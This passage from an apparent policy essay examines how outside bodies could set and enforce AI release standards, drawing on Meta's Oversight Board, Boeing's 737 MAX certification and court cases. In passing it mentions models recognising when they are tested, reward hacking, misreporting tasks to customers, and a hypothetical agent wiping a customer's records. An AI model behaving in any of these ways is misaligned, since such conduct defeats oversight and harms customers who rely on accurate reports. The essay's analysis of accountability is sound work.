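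But equal treatment depends on who joins. Google is helping to found SAFA, so it would have a say in a limit that one of its own models badly fails. SpaceXAI is not a founder and could ignore the limit. Even a company with a good record of cooperation can opt out of a voluntary scheme. Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Fladgate describes as a first for a major model. A law could require every company to comply, but it would also make it harder to justify excluding smaller developers from the drafting.

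### Comparing companies

Gray Swan ranked the companies without any standard-setting body. It pays for its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions, although it has also developed safety tests with Nvidia, one of the companies it ranks. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models. Neither arrangement would have covered GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI never sold it, but an outside body with access before release could have tested it.

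A standard-setting body could also make companies report results using the same measures. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra mostly compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. A hospital can learn from it that OpenAI has improved, but not whether to buy from OpenAI or Anthropic.

League tables are weakened by developers training for them. Models also increasingly recognise tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has some evidence that the rankings are still informative, because models that scored better in its test also tended to do better in real use. It also found that models prone to reasoning about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is the opposite of what most people would fear. OpenAI was studying its own models, so it would be useful for an outsider to repeat the study.

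### Demanding an explanation, and Meta's Oversight Board

Bovens defines accountability as requiring a forum that can question an actor and pass judgement. When journalists asked OpenAI about GPT-6.1, the company chose how much to answer, whereas an outside body could insist on an answer.

Meta has tried something like this for posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2020 it set up the Oversight Board, a group of outside lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians, and funded it through a trust that Meta cannot take money back from. The board can overrule Meta on individual posts, and Meta must obey unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta has to reply in public within 60 days, but it may reject the recommendations.

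In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had implemented 75 per cent of the more than 300 recommendations it had made. That is an impressive share for advice the board cannot enforce. However, a clearer notice to users counts the same as a change that would lose Meta money or political goodwill. In 2022, for example, the board made 32 recommendations about "cross-check", a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Meta accepted 26 in full or in part, but declined to publicly label the politicians and business partners who benefited.

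A 2023 case showed the difference between rulings and recommendations. Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, had threatened his opponents with violence in a video. Meta removed the video, as the board ordered, but refused the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months.

Meta has also kept the power to amend its rules. In January 2025 it loosened those on hateful conduct and ended its American fact-checking programme. The board said in April that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its usual procedure. By then the new rules were in force, and the board had to decide individual cases under them.

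An AI body with power over individual releases would be in the same position. It could order OpenAI to delay GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI could then rewrite the criterion for GPT-6.3. The duty to reply would still be useful. If OpenAI had been required to say publicly, by a deadline, whether GPT-6.2 had passed the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, outsiders would know more than they do now.

A forum also needs true answers to its questions. In 2021 the Oversight Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check. The board had put formal questions to Facebook, but it learned from newspaper reports based on a leak that the programme was much larger than Facebook had suggested.

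### Boeing and divided responsibility

The most serious loss is that responsibility may become so divided that nobody answers for a failure. Suppose an outside body had approved GPT-6.1 Astra and an agent running on the model had then wiped a customer's records. OpenAI could point to the approval, the body could point to the assessor's report, and the assessor could point to tests that OpenAI had agreed to in advance.

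Something similar happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, as federal law allows. They acted for the FAA but stayed on Boeing's payroll. A few dozen FAA staff supervised Boeing's programme, which had about 1,500 people.

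During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about these changes, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. A House of Representatives committee found that four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of a 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation. The pilot described the outcome as catastrophic, but none of the four told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived possible undue pressure in their work.

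After the crashes, Boeing maintained it had followed the certification process, while FAA officials said Boeing had not told them enough. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

Boeing did answer for the crashes financially. The case differs from moving an AI standard out of a company, because the FAA was already an outside authority and had handed part of its work back to Boeing. It is therefore mainly a warning to a body that takes on more than its staff can check. If SAFA or a government agency had 40 testers to oversee seven developers, it would be tempted to deputise OpenAI's engineers, who would have the same divided loyalties as Boeing's representatives.

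Congress kept delegation after the crashes but changed its terms. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the individual representatives, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and bars manufacturers' managers from interfering with the representatives' work. An AI law could copy these rules. It could also keep the developer liable for harm its model causes, regardless of what the outside body decided, and hold each assessor separately accountable for its own findings.

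Companies may also welcome the chance to hand an awkward decision to someone else. In January 2021 Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely and asked the Oversight Board to rule on it. The board upheld the suspension but pointed out that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite penalties. It accused the company of trying to avoid its responsibilities and gave it six months to choose a proper penalty. An AI standards body would need the same power to send a decision back to the company.

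### When a certificate becomes a defence

Developers could also use approval as a defense in court, as a medical device maker did in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A patient had sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The US Supreme Court held that he could not bring his state-law claims, because the federal regulator had approved the device before sale and a clause in the medical device statute overrode them. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician keep the damages she had won after an injection of an approved drug led to the amputation of part of her arm. The drug statute had no clause overriding state-law claims like hers.

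A legislature can therefore choose how much protection approval gives. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided it leaves no gap in liability. Legal protection for developers should meet the same condition. If approval counts only as evidence of care, as under California's SB 813, an injured person can still show that the company knew something the assessor did not.

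Approval can mislead customers even when it has no legal effect. The best remedy is probably to state the approval's limits on the certificate itself. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model at a single moment. They also want any new body to state plainly that its early results deserve only provisional confidence. But a certificate for processes would have the same blind spot as ISO/IEC 42001.

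### Low minimums and stricter promises

A company that meets a shared limit may see no reason to do better. Jain said OpenAI holds models to a particularly high standard before public release. If the limit were 5 per cent, a manager who wanted to release a model at 4 per cent could ask why OpenAI should wait when no rival had to.

A common standard can lead careful developers to relax their precautions, and how much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose that three developers have independent yearly chances of causing a disaster of 1, 1 and 10 per cent. The chance of at least one disaster is about 12 per cent. If a common standard brings all three to 3 per cent, that chance falls to about 9 per cent, even though the two careful developers have become three times as dangerous. When a single developer can cause a catastrophe, raising the minimum standard can reduce the overall risk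 even if the most careful developers become somewhat less safe.

Everyday harm, by contrast, can rise under a shared standard. Suppose the two careful developers' models handle 90 per cent of all tasks and misreport 1 per cent of those, while the third developer's models handle the rest and misreport 10 per cent. Customers then get a false account of 1.9 per cent of tasks. If all three developers drift to the standard's limit of 3 per cent, customers get more false accounts than before.

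Careful developers may not drift. No standard required the low reward-hacking rate that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra, and customers who want reliable models will keep paying for them. The record of Responsible Care suggests that customer demand is less reassuring when the dangers fall on people who aren't customers.

A standard can also protect stricter promises by requiring each company to publish any internal standard stricter than the minimum and follow it until the company announces a change. As with California's law, this requirement would give companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The standard-setting body could give companies some reward for exceeding the minimum by publishing how far each one exceeds it.

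### What the company and the body keep between them

OpenAI chose to tell reporters why it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. An outside body bound by confidentiality might have rejected the model in private, and the public would have learned less. INPO graded nuclear plants in much the same way, without publishing the grades.

Some secrecy is unavoidable. A detailed report on how a model helps attackers would itself help them. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They propose three tiers of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They want to settle the tiers before the first sensitive finding because national security labels tend to spread when nobody has defined their limits.

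For GPT-6.1, the public tier could have included the version tested, the kinds of behaviour examined, the limit, the result and the reasons for the decision. Publishing these would have given competitors little useful information. The body could keep the test tasks secret and still report that the model had failed them.

### Who judges the outside body

An outside body with all five powers would also need to answer to someone. Nguyen and colleagues see the same conflict of interest in industry funding as in company-paid credit ratings. They propose funding the work of defining "safe" entirely from outside the industry, letting developers fund shared testing tools, and giving the evaluations to separate public-interest institutions. They would also put developers' funding and model access in the same multi-year agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

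Splitting the work would make it harder for developers to control all of it. It would also create more organisations that could blame one another, as Boeing and the FAA did. The founding agreement would have to specify who is responsible for a bad definition, a faulty tool and a missed danger. The system would also need neutral funding, and the proposal does not identify anyone willing to provide it.

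| Check on the body | Who can use it | What it corrects best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Usually the developer that lost | A wrong refusal | A wrong approval |
| Open records | Anyone | Favouritism and poor reasoning | Whatever the body may keep secret |
| Public seats on the board | The people who hold them | Rules that neglect the public | Technical decisions that never reach the board |
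| Government review | An agency or a court | Any decision or rule | Errors the government cannot see or does not mind |

Appeals tend to favour developers. OpenAI would have had a strong reason to appeal if the body had blocked GPT-6.2 Astra, but if the body had approved the model by mistake, the people the model later harmed would not yet have known that they had a complaint. A body that hears appeals only from developers will therefore become more wary of refusing models than of approving them. Meta's Oversight Board first heard appeals from people whose posts Meta had removed, and in 2021 it began to hear from people who wanted a post taken down. An AI body could likewise let researchers, customers or public interest groups challenge an approval. It would have to filter the challenges, since rivals would have a commercial reason to bring them. The Oversight Board received well over a million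 appeals in 2022 and decided about a dozen cases.

Public seats help mainly with questions of value, such as how much danger is acceptable. FINRA has more public than industry members on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board slowly moves away from the public's priorities. They suggest reserved seats for public interest groups and allied governments, and protected funding to study effects on privacy and other rights. The seats need to carry votes. Public members would need their own technical staff, or they would have to rely on the developers' engineers to explain what they were voting on.

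Government review is the strongest of the four because it can reverse a decision and change the rule behind it. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its standards, but some of the board's staff still leaked confidential lists of planned inspections to the accounting firm KPMG, which had hired one of their former colleagues. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The leak came to light because someone inside KPMG reported it, not through the SEC's oversight of the board.

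The quality of review also depends on the government that carries it out. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax", according to Fladgate, while California's governor ordered a review of how to strengthen his state's safety laws. Federal officials could ignore a private body that California supervises closely. A law could reduce the dependence on one administration by requiring the reviewing agency to publish its reasons by a deadline and allowing challenges to them in court.

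Open records cannot change a decision, but the other checks work badly without them. A researcher cannot challenge the approval of GPT-6.2 Astra without knowing the grounds for it, and a public board member who sees only a summary can do little more than trust the staff. In the United States, a private body would not have to open its records by default, because the federal Freedom of Information Act covers government agencies and does not apply to FINRA. A legislature that wanted to start with one requirement should probably make the body publish each decision, the rule it applied and its reasons.
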